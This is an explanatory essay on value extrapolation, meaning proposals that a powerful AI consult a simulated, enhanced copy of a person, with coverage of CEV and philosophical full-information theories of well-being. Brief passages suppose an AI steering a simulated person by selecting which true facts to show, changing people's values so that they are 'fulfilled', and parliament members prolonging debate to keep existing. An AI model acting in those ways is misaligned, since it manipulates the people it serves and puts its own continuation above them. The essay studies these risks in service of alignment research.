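# Value extrapolation through human simulation: does enhancing a simulated person's reasoning change their values?

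## The proposal to ask a simulated, improved version of a person

Value extrapolation is the attempt to work out what a person would want after specified changes, such as learning more facts or having longer to think. The idea comes from moral philosophy, and some artificial intelligence researchers have adopted it as a way to decide what a very powerful machine should do. In one version, a computer runs a model detailed enough to give the answers a particular human would give (a simulated person). The operator improves the model's knowledge or reasoning (an enhancement), and the improved model answers on the person's behalf. The main difficulty is that the enhancement may alter the psychology that made the preferences that person's own.

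Will Pearson proposed a simple version of this idea as a safe wish. He would ask a powerful AI for a future in which he did not regret having made the wish. Because an AI could grant that by killing him or removing his capacity for regret, Pearson specified that the judge would be himself at the moment of wishing, informed about the future that would follow. The AI would in effect describe possible futures to a virtual copy of him, from various viewpoints, and look for one that left the copy without regret.

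Rob Bensinger, whose profile on the forum LessWrong lists communications work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, replied that the proposal faces a dilemma. No human can understand every situation a far more intelligent machine might conceive. If the AI leaves the simulated Will as he is, it will sometimes ask him about futures he cannot understand, and his lack of regret will then mean little. The AI could instead change him so that he understands them, but because his reasoning and perception are closely tied to his personality, the new mind may no longer represent Will.

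Bensinger was not convinced by two reasons for deliberately leaving the simulated Will ignorant, namely that the real Will could not have weighed the information or would not have wanted to. A situation can be good or bad even when no human can work out why, so Will's inability does not make the information irrelevant. His unwillingness might matter more, but to find out whether he is unwilling, the AI has to ask him about a modification whose consequences he cannot yet judge. Only a Will who had the knowledge without the modification could settle the question, and the AI cannot produce one.

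Pearson had anticipated part of this. He suggested that if he could not grasp a whole future, many versions of him could each study a part. That avoids redesigning his mind, at least for futures that divide into pieces a human can follow. But someone still has to weigh the pieces against each other, and no single version has seen enough to do that.

Bensinger also worried that an AI could steer even an unmodified Will by choosing which true facts to show him. He added that a perfect simulation of Will would reproduce his mistakes, even when he is completely convinced that some future serves his values and is wrong.

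### Why anyone would enhance the simulation

That last problem is the reason for wanting enhancement. In an article comparing value extrapolation with theories in moral philosophy, the pseudonymous LessWrong writer crazy88 and a co-author described a person who reaches for a glass of bleach, believing it is water. They used the case to show why a person's good cannot simply be whatever they desire. A commenter on the article pointed out that an accurate model of this person predicts they will drink the bleach, yet anyone trying to help would hand them water. The commenter suggested splitting the model into beliefs and values, replacing the beliefs with the AI's better ones, and running the decision again, so that the person chooses water. This remedy depends on a model of a human being dividing neatly into beliefs and values, and the commenter expected an accurate model to be messy.

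Enhancement also looks attractive compared with the alternatives. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, imagined a "Golem Genie" that enforces whatever moral principles it is given, exactly as stated and throughout the universe. If those principles say that pleasure is the only good, the genie fills the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each repeating the most pleasurable experience possible. An instruction to satisfy human desires could also go wrong, because a powerful enough machine might find it easier to rewire people so that they want nothing except to lie on the ground. Muehlhauser and Helm quoted the philosopher David Chalmers's warning against an AI that makes sure "our values are fulfilled by changing our values."

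If the AI may enhance the simulated copy it consults, it can obtain approval by altering the copy's mind. The danger Chalmers described then applies to the copy, even though asking a simulation seems to guard against that danger by leaving the real person alone.

### Facts, time and capacities

How serious this is depends on what the enhancement adds, which may be facts, time to think, or new mental capacities. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gave an example of each in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004).

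In the example about facts, a man called Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is in it. The diamond is actually in box B. A Fred who knew this would ask for box B, and he is so similar to the actual Fred that people just say Fred wants box B, without mentioning the extrapolation. Anyone can test this by opening the boxes and letting Fred look.

Yudkowsky illustrated the effect of more time to think with a person who plans to reach a banana using an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. After another week's thought, they would see and prefer a simple method that needs only three ropes and a teddy bear. They would be using faculties they already have, and in principle the actual person could spend the week thinking and report back. This is part of the appeal of procedures such as Paul Christiano's, in which a simulated person gets a great deal of time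 and computing power but keeps an ordinary human mind. However, someone who deliberated for centuries might change in many ways unrelated to the problem.

Improving a person's capacities is harder than correcting their factual beliefs. Suppose Fred is a hunter-gatherer from a place where nobody has heard of artificial intelligence, and he is asked what the code of a safe AI should look like. He has to learn whole disciplines, acquire new skills, answer moral questions he does not yet know how to ask, and perhaps become smarter, so correcting a few facts will not help. Yudkowsky thought this would take years of successful teaching and that Fred's life could go in different ways that would probably lead to different AIs. He also asked whether today's Fred would recognize any of the people he might become.

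Fred could open a box to check for the diamond, but he cannot check what an enhanced version of himself would want, because he lacks the abilities he would need to do so. The engineer also has more to decide. The diamond's location is a single fact to add, whereas there are many ways to enhance a mind, and Fred's present wishes may not favour any of them. If two designs produce Freds who disagree, the difference may come from the designs and have little to do with Fred. His present self still matters, though. As Yudkowsky pointed out, Fred would not want an AI that turned the solar system into paperclips, even if he has never heard of the solar system or paperclips.

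Yudkowsky used thinking "faster" to cover both having more time to think and being smarter, for instance by having more neurons, a choice he acknowledged was arbitrary. To keep track of the risk, he introduced "distance", a measure of how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person's current self. At a short distance, the person would readily agree once they heard the explanation. At a medium distance, they would need long education and argument before the wish seemed obvious in retrospect. At a long distance, they would find the wish incomprehensible.

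He wanted a wish to count for less the further the extrapolated self was from the present one, and he wanted distance to reduce the weight of positive instructions more than that of warnings. For example, if our remote future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons no one alive can grasp, an AI should not push people to fill their lives with cheesecake, though it probably should stop them from destroying the cheesecakes they have. The rule limits the damage a bad extrapolation can do, but it offers little help in spotting one, because a wise wish can be as incomprehensible as a malfunction.

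### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky developed these ideas for coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), his 2004 proposal that an AI act on what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster", were closer to the people we wish we were, and had grown up further together. "Coherent" means that the AI would act only on wishes on which many extrapolated people strongly agree. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an encyclopedia entry that sets out Yudkowsky's later view, gives the example that nearly everyone might want to avoid becoming paperclips while disagreeing about the best pizza toppings. The AI would then prevent people from being turned into paperclips but would not impose a choice of toppings. If people's wishes turned out too chaotic to extrapolate, Yudkowsky wanted the young AI to call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down rather than guess.

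The purpose of CEV is to keep the builders of a powerful AI from permanently fixing their present values in place. The Arbital entry suggests that if the ancient Greeks had built such an AI, they would have told it to pursue glorious deaths in battle. They would have needed a way to let their morality improve without counting every change as an improvement. The entry names three valid directions of change: more knowledge, consideration of more arguments, and greater self-knowledge, with some increase in self-control. It does not list new mental capacities, yet it describes people who know everything the AI knows and think as fast as it does. It is hard to see how a human mind could meet that description without extensive rebuilding.

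In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed CEV as the task that a first "Friendly AI" should carry out. On Arbital, CEV is still the ideal thing to do with a superintelligence, for builders who are extremely confident that they can give it a very complicated goal, but it is no longer a goal for a first attempt. The advice there is to begin with an AI built for limited tasks, and perhaps agree on CEV as the target for a second AI. In a note dated 2023, Yudkowsky wrote that humans of present intelligence probably should not try to implement CEV, even with a long time to deliberate.

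crazy88 and a co-author argued that extrapolating humanity's volition might require at least partly extrapolating each person's, a step they called Personal CEV. Pearson's wish raises the same problem for just one person.

### Extrapolation, idealization and estimates

The improved person can be defined by idealization or by extrapolation. Idealization gives a person ideal properties, such as logical omniscience and infinite speed of thought, without specifying how anyone would acquire them. Extrapolation starts with the actual person and applies particular changes or experiences to them, and the result need not be ideal in any respect. CEV uses extrapolation, as do some ideal-advisor theories, which identify a person's good with what a perfected version of that person would advise.

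Extrapolation makes it easier to judge whether the final values are still Will's, because it changes him in steps. One can examine how each step affected his values and whether he would have agreed to it. An idealized Will has no such history to examine. The disadvantage of extrapolation is that somebody must choose the steps and their order, and different choices may lead to different people.

It also matters whether the improved person's answer defines what is good for someone or only estimates it. If it is a definition, Will's good is whatever the improved Will would want for him. A definition has to give a plausible answer in every case, while an estimate can be useful even if it is somewhat wrong. crazy88 and the co-author treated Personal CEV as an estimate and concluded that certain objections could defeat a definition of value without defeating Personal CEV. Yudkowsky uses both ideas,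 however. The Arbital entry pairs CEV with a theory that defines the word "right" by what an extrapolated self would want.

Treating the improved Will's answer as an estimate of his good helps only if there is something to compare it with. The commenter who discussed the bleach offered chess as a model. No computer can search the whole game, but a program can look for approximately good moves because the rules define winning. Nobody has an equivalent rule for Will's good, so an estimate of it could be mistaken, and there is no independent measure of his values that would reveal the mistake. If the answer instead defines his good, an enhancement that changes his values also changes his good, and the answer cannot be wrong unless the definition also specifies which enhancements are legitimate.

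### Terminal values and contamination

A terminal value is something a person wants for its own sake, not as a means to something else. People seem to have many of them. The Arbital entry cites a list by the philosopher William Frankena that begins with life, consciousness and activity and has dozens of items. The bleach case is easy because the terminal values do not change. Both before and after the correction, the thirsty person wanted a drink that would do them good, and only their belief about the glass changed. Fred likewise wanted the diamond throughout.

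A change in a terminal value is harder to assess, though it need not be a corruption. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it because Steve hurts people, but this is a rationalization of his hatred for Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky would extrapolate a Fred with less hatred, find that this Fred is horrified by the plan, and leave the murder out of Fred's volition. The procedure changes what Fred feels, and its defence is that the actual Fred already wants to feel differently.

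Contamination is a change in the simulated person's values that comes from the enhancement procedure rather than from reasons the person would accept. In an absurd and obvious example from Yudkowsky, a machine replaces Fred with a potted plant and decodes the waving of its leaves. Calling this an extrapolation of Fred's volition does not make the result Fred's. A realistic case would be far less obvious. Suppose the simulated Will no longer cares much about his friends after his memory is enlarged. He may have understood something about friendship that he had missed, or the new circuitry may have weakened the attachment as a side effect. In either case, he might give fluent reasons for his indifference.

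An obvious test is whether the actual person endorses a change to themselves or its result. CEV includes a version of this test, since the AI is supposed to ask whether Fred wants a given desire to count before asking what his extrapolated volition wants. The test works for Fred's hatred because Fred already has an opinion about it. For a capacity that Will has never had, the test raises Bensinger's dilemma again. Will cannot judge beforehand what the capacity would do to him, and if he approves afterward, it is doubtful whether the changed mind has the right to speak for him.

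## Philosophical arguments about the fully informed self

To explain what makes something good for a person, philosophers described improved versions of people long before anyone proposed to simulate one. Cases like the glass of bleach led many of them to full-information accounts, in which a person's good depends on what they would want if they knew all the relevant facts. Most of these accounts are subjectivist, meaning that the right sort of desire makes a thing good for the person rather than just detecting goodness that was already there.

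### Informed desire from Mill to Harsanyi

John Stuart Mill's test of competent judges helped inspire these accounts. By this test, if someone fully acquainted with two options prefers one for its own sake, leaving morality aside, that option does more for their well-being, whatever other properties the options have.

crazy88 and the article's co-author, Luke Muehlhauser, collected several later definitions. In 1874, Henry Sidgwick considered the idea that a man's future good is what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw all the consequences of every action open to him. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, quotes another passage in which Sidgwick gives the person a "perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of what it would be like to attain the thing desired. Someone could know every fact about a life and still be unable to imagine how it would feel, so an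 emotional forecast may take abilities that the person does not have.

John Rawls (1971) identified a person's good with the plan they would choose after carefully considering, in light of all the relevant facts, what it would be like to carry out the possible plans. Richard Brandt developed a form of utilitarianism in a 1979 book in which, according to the writer Gwern's summary in *Against utilitarianism*, utility is the degree to which the desires of a person's ideal, fully informed self are satisfied. John Harsanyi (1982) defined a person's rational wants as the preferences they would have if they knew every relevant fact, reasoned with the utmost care, and were in the state of mind "most conducive to rational choice."

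Rawls gives the person time for careful reflection as well as facts. Harsanyi's condition about the person's state of mind could cover anything from being well rested to having a different temperament, and anyone building his ideal chooser would have to decide what it covers.

Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well Being, and Reasonable Desires*, showed why these definitions tend to grow. A person may want a strong drug because they do not know its long-term effects, so the definition has to give them information about the drug. But they may be unable to understand the information, so they also need the capacity to understand it. To choose well between two films, they need to know what effect each would have on them, and perhaps only someone who has seen both films knows that. Shemmer ends up with a definition in which something is good for me if and only if I would desire it under four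 conditions:

- I have full information about all the possible lives available to me.
- I have the capacity to understand that information.
- I have experienced all of those lives.
- I am instrumentally rational, which means that I choose suitable means to my ends.

The definition started with correcting a mistake about a drug, but it ended with someone who has new mental capacities and the experience of many lives. That is a much larger enhancement than telling Fred where the diamond is.

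### Why Railton made the informed self an advisor

A fully informed self's desires often do not suit the person they are supposed to help. Someone who wants to see a film benefits from looking up when it starts, but their fully informed self already knows the times and has no desire to look them up. If the informed self's desires for itself determined what is good for the moviegoer, checking the times would have no value for them. Shemmer gives another example, in which an uneducated labourer's informed self has learned mathematics and enjoys proving complicated theorems. Its desire to solve a hard mathematical problem has little to do with a good life for the labourer.

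Peter Railton's 1986 definition avoids this. He defines a person's good as "what he would want himself to want, or to pursue" if he contemplated his present situation while fully and vividly informed about himself and his circumstances, and free of cognitive error and lapses of instrumental rationality. The informed moviegoer would want their actual self, who does not know the times, to look them up. Connie Rosati later named such accounts ideal advisor theories.

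Railton's definition does not explain how the informed self, as advisor, should adapt its own wishes to the actual person's situation, and Shemmer thinks that it needs to. Suppose the advisor wants leisure for itself and hard work for the actual person. This might show only that the advisor has a perverse desire to see that person suffer. Requiring the advisor to be benevolent would make the definition circular, because being benevolent means trying to promote someone's well-being, which the definition was supposed to explain. An advisor with a trained palate might sensibly not want fine wine for the actual person, who would not enjoy it enough to justify the price, but this reasoning also relies on a prior idea of what is good for the person.

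Shemmer then imagines that the informed self has a religious conversion, which the information permits but does not require, and wants the actual person to convert too. Shemmer answers that advice should count only if the actual person could in principle reasonably accept it. They need not understand the justification, as long as somebody they have good reason to trust could. He concludes that what the informed self can reasonably want for the actual person depends on what information it could reliably convey. This would exclude the convert's advice, but Shemmer admits that the resulting notion of well-being clashes with ordinary intuitions. He thinks we must give up either those intuitions or the desire-based theory.

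### Rosati's argument about authority

Shemmer's convert came to want something new after learning the facts. In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, Rosati (1995) argued that making someone fully informed may itself require turning them into a different person. The paper begins with choices between a secular life and a religious one, between the arts and business, and between a life that draws on the intellect and one that develops empathy. Whichever life a person chooses, they will come to value some of what it contains, so they are partly choosing who to become.

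Her argument runs as follows:

1. A person's traits and capacities affect what they can take in. Consider a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. She can be told that this makes them uncomfortable, but without empathy she cannot fully comprehend their discomfort.
2. A fully informed advisor has to comprehend, intellectually and imaginatively, all the ways in which the woman's life could go.
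3. The advisor therefore needs emotional capacities that the woman may lack, and giving her those capacities changes her traits.
4. The changed woman may care about different things.
5. A person's good has to connect with what that person cares about. If the actual woman is unmoved by the wishes of her empathetic advisor, those wishes may have no authority over her.

Norlin (1995), who gave the example of the friends in a review of Rosati's article, compared the woman to someone who hates chocolate. That person does not have to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of them wants them to.

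The fifth step is a form of internalism about a person's good. According to Shemmer, Rosati requires that learning what you would desire under the ideal conditions should matter to you at least a little, even if the thing itself still doesn't appeal to you. The woman might reply that the fully informed person is "not really her." Robert Noggle similarly wrote in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* that the goals used to judge a person's life must not be completely alien to that person's own.

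Rosati also worried that making someone fully informed changes their personality in so many ways that nobody can be sure it hasn't introduced objectionable traits. An advisor with such traits would have all the facts and might reason without error. This worry is very close to the concern about contamination.

She allowed that the advisor can keep its authority despite some differences between the two selves, and that the informed person need not be the same person in the ordinary sense. On her account, the advisor's authority depends on whether the informed standpoint addresses the concerns that made the actual person look for a wider view. By this standard, the woman might accept advice from an empathetic self if she already worried about how she treated her friends. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, defended full-information accounts along similar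 lines. He argued that a person's ideals are part of their motivations, even when they conflict with the person's other motivations, so a person who falls short of an ideal may still have reason to listen to a self who meets it. But an ideal can support only changes that the person already has some view about, and the person has never considered many of the changes that an advisor would need.

Other replies challenge internalism itself. Sarch (2010) examined five arguments Rosati gave for it and concluded that none succeeds. If he is right, something can benefit the woman even if she is incapable of caring about it, and her indifference to her advisor does not show that the advice is wrong. But to show that the advice is right, someone would still have to explain why this changed self's wishes determine her good when another changed self's wishes do not.

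Norlin made a more modest reply, pointing out that Rosati's arguments apply to accounts in which the advisor knows everything there is to know about the options. If "full information" meant everything the person can know, Rosati might accept the account. Under this definition, the operator of a simulation would supply facts but leave the person's capacities unchanged. This approach probably protects the advisor's authority better than any other reply, but it gives up the help enhancement was supposed to provide with futures the actual person cannot understand.

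### Comparing lives by living them

Rosati also argued that a fully informed advisor is impossible, because each life can be fully appreciated only by someone who is already a certain sort of person. Choosing between sympathetic attention to others and resolute obtuseness, unlike choosing between licorice and peach ice cream, means choosing which sensibilities to cultivate and which to suppress. In Norlin's summary, an advisor who could appreciate both lives would be so chameleon-like that they had no independent personality with which to prefer one. Norlin replied that Rosati had not shown such a being to be impossible, only that trying to imagine one leads to vexing problems.

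In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, David Sobel (1994) made a related argument that the approach is unworkable, and crazy88 and Muehlhauser discussed four of his objections.

**Too many voices.** A person's outlook changes over time, and so would the outlook of their fully informed self. The person therefore has many ideal advisors, one for each moment, and they may disagree. Choosing the advisor from one moment seems arbitrary. Combining their views requires comparing the strength of their preferences, which is as difficult as comparing the well-being of different people. The claim that all the advisors would agree would need a substantial defence.

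In the discussion of Gwern's article, the LessWrong commenter torekp argued that a theory of well-being need not rank every pair of lives, just as a definition of baldness should not draw a sharp line between two heads with almost the same amount of hair. If a person's informed selves recommend different lives, those lives may be incomparable. This is a good reply to the demand for a single verdict, but it works less well if the selves disagree because the operator enhanced them in different ways, since their disagreement might then be weak evidence about the lives being compared.

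**Amnesia and sudden recall.** Sobel's next two objections rest on the claims that some lives can be evaluated only by someone who has experienced them, and that experiencing one life can make it impossible to experience another without bias. In one of his examples, a person who has had many kisses can no longer find out what a given kiss would have been like as their first. Sobel thought the most plausible remedy was to let the advisor live each life in turn, with amnesia after each one, and restore all the memories at the end.

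He objected that suddenly remembering a life may be very different from having lived it. The advisor who has recovered every memory has a new outlook, formed by all the lives together, and may misjudge a life that felt quite different to someone who knew no other. In this case, enhancement interferes with the judgement it was supposed to improve, because the memories that let the advisor compare the lives also change how each life seems.

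In the discussion under crazy88's article, Yudkowsky replied that the advisor need not live the lives. It could be an abstract model that represents what would happen to the original human in each life and evaluates the results. It would forget nothing, so it would not need amnesia. He also did not think that living a life always leads to a better judgement of it. A version of him addicted to heroin would think heroin a great idea, but he would not want that craving to count as a reason to give him heroin. He wanted to judge his possible future experiences by his present values, including the experience of having new desires fulfilled.

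Yudkowsky acknowledged that this moves Sobel's difficulty elsewhere. Someone still has to build a model that cares about future selves as the person does, without taking on the force of every desire those selves would have. The model would also need values about conscious experiences without being conscious itself, and he had no good idea how to do that. The reply also depends on whether knowledge about a life can replace experience of it. In a 2006 doctoral thesis that Gwern summarizes, Anton Tupa argued that a judge could assess a life without taking up its point of view, because knowing what something is like is not evaluative in any important sense. Sobel's first claim contradicts this for at least some lives.

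**Madness.** Sobel's other objection to the amnesia model is that living all those lives and then recovering the memories might drive the advisor insane. One can require the advisor to be sane, but perhaps anyone similar enough to the original person to speak for them would go mad, in which case no suitable advisor exists. Gwern dismissed the possibility as an obvious anthropomorphism, and an abstract model such as Yudkowsky's would not have a nervous breakdown. But Sobel was discussing an advisor who resembles the person. If a model stays sane because its psychology is unlike a human's, there must be some other reason to think it represents that human.

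Gwern's more general reply was that Sobel demands a judge who never makes mistakes. Gwern treated lives as computer programs and applied Rice's theorem, according to which no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given nontrivial property. If being a good life is such a property, any computable judge will fail on some lives, whether or not it has amnesia. Gwern thought that similar cases would defeat almost any moral system, so Sobel's argument proves too much. If judges may make mistakes, they can work with incomplete information. In a 2006 thesis, Stephen Campbell similarly proposed comparing lives in pairs to produce a ranking that is accurate but not perfectly precise.

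This is a good defence of an advisor whose answers are estimates, but it works best if the mistakes are random or small. If an enhancement made every simulated person care less about their friends, it would bias all the estimates in the same direction, and comparing more lives would not correct the bias.

**Better off dead.** An advisor who has experienced a nearly perfect existence might conclude that the actual person is so limited that they would be better off dead. Sobel worried that the advisor would judge the actual life by comparison with its own. People may be similarly unable to judge fairly what their lives would be like if an accident caused severe mental damage, because they see mainly what they would lose. Sobel did not claim that the advisor's conclusion is always wrong, since death is sometimes good for someone.

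Yudkowsky traced this objection to prospect theory, in which people evaluate outcomes as gains or losses from their present position. A loss typically hurts about 2 to 2.5 times as much as an equal gain pleases. Experimenters can exploit this to make people's preferences circular, so Yudkowsky thought any coherent extrapolation would have to replace judgements of gain and loss with judgements about the outcomes themselves. The advisor would then no longer regard the actual person's life as a terrible loss. It would also have an accurate model of that person, so it could tell that small improvements would bring them great joy.

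Another commenter thought the advisor would do better to recommend enhancing the actual person than to recommend death, since anyone who knows how to enhance a simulated person can presumably do the same for the actual one. However, the actual person may not want to be enhanced, and the advisor could favor the idea because of the same enhancement that made an ordinary life look worthless.

Yudkowsky's remedy solves the problem that Sobel described by changing how the simulated person values things. Some people may regard their stronger reaction to losses as a bias they would like to be rid of, but others may think it right to mind losing what they have more than they would enjoy gaining something new. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's general point that the limitations removed by full-information accounts "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value." Removing them could leave the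 advisor with coherent preferences that are no longer a good guide to the person's own.

### Loeb and the limits of psychology

In *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (1995), Don Loeb largely agreed with Sobel but relied more on practical facts about human beings. He began by acknowledging why the theories are attractive. A man who wants to see someone hanged stops wanting it when he learns that the person is the defence attorney, not the accused. A philosopher who dreams of becoming a lifeguard becomes less keen after learning that lifeguards earn even less than philosophers. In both cases the new information seems to improve the desire.

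According to Gwern's summary, Loeb objected that a person would need lifetimes to learn everything relevant, and that their judgements might keep changing as they learned more. Loeb considered it implausible to limit the relevant information to the science of the person's own time, because the person's good would then depend on when they lived.

Gwern replied that these are problems for humans, not for a sufficiently powerful agent. Loeb had anticipated this reply and argued that the laws of human psychology make such a fully informed person impossible. Gwern objected that human psychology is only one of many that the laws of physics allow. This does leave room for an agent that could absorb all the information, but Loeb's question was about a particular individual, and an agent whose psychology is merely physically possible may have little in common with them. The same difficulty would affect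 a simulated person. The simulation could study for many lifetimes, but to prevent exhaustion, boredom or forgetting, the operator might have to alter the psychology it was supposed to reproduce.

### A parliament of possible selves

crazy88 and Muehlhauser proposed a different way for the simulation to represent one person. Their parliamentary model, inspired by a 2009 proposal from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, uses many versions of the person, extrapolated from different starting times and along different paths of development. Some of these versions become members of a parliament, where they vote and trade with one another over the choices to be made. The authors offered the result as an estimate.

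The parliament offers a way to handle too many voices. The authors said they would consider themselves better informed about their own values if they knew the result of such a vote. Yudkowsky also called Bostrom's parliament the best model yet offered, and thought the number of voices was limited only by the available hardware. The model avoids both of Sobel's objections about amnesia because no member has to live more than one life.

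Sobel's claim that some lives must be experienced to be evaluated is still a problem. No member of the parliament has lived all the lives, so members may misjudge the value of their own life relative to the others. The authors thought the parliament as a whole might still know enough to reach a good outcome. They did not think the model clearly answers the better-off-dead objection, since a parliament of highly enhanced people could share the same contempt for an ordinary life.

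Someone also has to appoint the members. If most of the lives a person could live would drive them insane, appointing members at random could produce what the authors called "a vote by the mad." Excluding the mad seems reasonable, but the operator would then have to tell a disordered self from one who has reached a surprising conclusion. The authors also noted that if the simulations are accurate enough, the members may themselves be beings to whom the operator has moral obligations. An abstract model of the kind Yudkowsky described is supposed to avoid creating such beings.

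Several commenters doubted that the procedure would serve the original person. One suggested that the members might prolong the debate to keep existing, or favour whichever life would make the person most like themselves. The members could even decide that the person is not really them and try to make that person's life as amusing as possible. Another commenter pointed out that few people accept a vote among humans as the final way to compare their well-being, and saw no reason to accept a vote among versions of one person more readily.

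For anyone worried about contamination, the parliament's main advantage is that it can include selves who developed in different ways. If these selves agree, their agreement is less likely to come from something peculiar to one path of development. But if every path uses the same enhancement, they might agree because of a side effect they all share.

### Why idealize at all?

All these proposals assume that the wishes of an improved person deserve more weight than those of the actual one. In *Why idealize?*, Enoch (2005) asked what entitles a subjectivist to assume this. He drew an analogy with reading a watch to learn the time. Repairing the watch makes sense because the time does not depend on it, and a better watch shows the time more reliably. If the time were whatever the watch showed, every reading would be correct, and this reason for repairing it would disappear.

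If value is independent of anyone's attitudes, enhancing a person is like repairing a watch so that it tells the time more accurately. When an enhanced Will reaches a new verdict about friendship, he may have discovered something the actual Will missed, although a bad enhancement could also lead him to the wrong verdict. If Will's attitudes make things valuable for him, there is no independent fact for him to have missed. A subjectivist then needs another reason to prefer the enhanced Will's verdict, and to prefer one enhancement to another. *On the limits of idealized values* lists many possible idealizations, from full information to arbitrary degrees of intelligence, will-power and empathy.

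Enoch thought that subjectivists face a dilemma. They have a natural reason to rely on actual desires, but actual desires often give implausible answers about what is good for people. Idealized desires give better answers, but he thought that the only good reasons for using them require giving up subjectivism. He considered and rejected the following defences:

- **Idealized desires give the right answers.** Enoch replied that many different theories could in principle be made to give those answers, so a theory needs some further reason in its favour.
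- **People already try to improve their desires.** When they are unsure whether something is good for them, they often try to imagine it more fully. The philosopher David Lewis had suggested this as a reason to idealize. Enoch replied that ordinary people do this because they believe, rightly or wrongly, that value is independent of them and that fuller imagination helps them find it.

Enoch conceded that his argument does not defeat subjectivists who want to revise the ordinary idea of value. Sobel pointed out in 2009 that many prominent defenders of idealization had offered their theories as just such revisions, so the concession weakens Enoch's conclusion.

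The blog post *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006) gives another reason for idealizing. If disapproving of something is enough to make it wrong for you, then you can never be mistaken about morality, moral progress is impossible, and reflection is pointless. This is a reason to give some attitudes more weight than others, but it does not show that extra memory, greater empathy or the experience of a thousand lives produces the right attitudes.

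In a 2009 reply, Sobel argued more specifically that the purpose of idealization is to give the person an accurate idea of what an option would be like. Someone who wants to marry their high-school sweetheart, without realizing that the two are incompatible, wants the marriage they falsely imagine and, in that sense, does not want the one they would get. Idealization does track an independent fact, but that fact is what the marriage would be like, not whether it would be good. A subjectivist can therefore say that the informed desire makes the option good.

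Sobel illustrated this with a careful test to find someone's favourite ice cream flavour. The tester cleanses the person's palate between flavours, makes sure they are equally hungry each time, and varies the order. These steps help the person experience the flavours accurately, and the tester does not need to know beforehand which flavour the person ought to prefer. Sobel also doubted that philosophers had chosen full information to get the answers they wanted, since it is hard to know what a highly idealized person would want.

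Enoch had also claimed that a person's good must be connected with that person as they actually are. Sobel agreed that a person's good should not be alien to them, but he did not think they must already desire it. Someone who would like butter pecan ice cream if they tried it need not feel alienated from it just because they do not want it yet. People also ask locals to recommend restaurants without worrying that the answers will give them alien desires.

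Sobel's defence of idealization can help to separate enhancements that let a person judge better by their existing tastes from those that change the tastes themselves. Cleansing a person's palate helps them to taste the ice cream. Giving them a new sense of taste would change which flavours they like, so the flavour they chose might not be the one the original person would enjoy most. Correcting Fred's belief about the diamond is like cleansing the palate. Greater empathy is harder to classify, because it improves a person's forecast of how others will feel and may also change how much they care.

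Sobel's defence also faces a problem he raised himself in 1994, when he doubted that anyone could have an accurate forecast of every possible life. In 2009 he acknowledged that an idealization loses the support of his argument to the extent that it cannot provide such a forecast. His defence is therefore strongest for limited improvements that help the actual person understand their options.

Enoch responded in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, again challenging theorists who let only some of our actual responses determine what is valuable. Dale Dorsey, a philosopher at the University of Kansas, thinks critics and defenders have both overlooked the different roles idealization can play in a subjectivist theory. He argues that subjectivism itself requires idealized attitudes, though not in the way most subjectivists believe. If Dorsey is right, a subjectivist has a reason to idealize people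 that does not automatically support giving them full information or full experience. Those two additions led Rosati and Sobel to doubt whether the resulting advisor could still speak for the original person.

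## Arguments about which changes a person's values survive

Sobel's ice cream test suggests that an enhancement should leave people's tastes alone, but people sometimes want to change, as Fred does when he hopes to stop hating. An operator therefore needs a way to allow good changes while preventing contamination. The natural candidate is the person's own approval, which the operator could seek before the change, at each small step, or afterward.

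### Approval in advance

Suppose the operator asks the actual Will whether his simulated copy may have a much larger memory, and Will agrees. He has not agreed that the copy may stop caring about his friends, because nobody has told him that this could happen.

The operator could test the enhancement on a copy of Will and report the result to him. If the copy cares less about Will's friends and can explain why in terms Will understands, Will can judge the explanation and hardly needs the enhancement. If he cannot understand the explanation, Bensinger's dilemma leads to a regress. A Will with the larger memory could judge the change, but the operator doesn't yet know whether that Will may speak for the actual one. The operator could build another Will to assess the first enhanced one, but then someone would have to approve the new assessor, and so on.

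The philosopher L. A. Paul found a similar difficulty in ordinary life. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), she imagined an offer to become a vampire. Your friends have accepted and say they love it, but that no human can understand what it is like. Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches people something they could not have learned without having it, as tasting an unfamiliar fruit does. She calls it personally transformative if it changes what they care about most or how they see themselves. Having a first child can be both. People usually choose by imagining each outcome and asking how much they would value it, but prospective parents cannot fully imagine having a child, and they may value different things once they have one.

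Paul suggested that people can still choose rationally by asking whether they want to discover what the new life would be like and who they would become. Will could approve an enhancement for that reason. But the new parent lives with the new preferences, whereas the actual Will stays as he is and has to live with a changed copy's decisions. His curiosity about what the copy would become is a poor reason to let it decide what happens to him.

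People sometimes defer to judgements they cannot follow. A patient who doesn't understand a surgeon's technique still agrees to the operation because other patients have recovered. Yudkowsky could imagine handing the world over to an incomprehensible volition, but he wanted a comprehensible reason to do it. A good track record would be such a reason. Surgeons can build one because doctors and patients largely agree on what recovery is. To establish a track record for an enhancement, someone would have to count the cases in which it left people with the right values.

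The operator could also skip the question of method and show the actual person the result. Yudkowsky considered appointing a "Last Judge", a tolerant and broad-minded person who would see the outcome of the extrapolation and answer only yes or no. The serious drawback he saw was that a veto by the unchanged person could block moral progress as well as a corrupted extrapolation. If someone had shown Americans of 1800 the America of 2000, many would have been horrified, and even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage.

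### What CEV's clause about extrapolation does

CEV includes a clause that seems to answer the regress. The AI is supposed to work out our wishes "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated", so people have a say in how their wishes are extrapolated. This is why Yudkowsky has the AI first check whether Fred wants a given desire to count.

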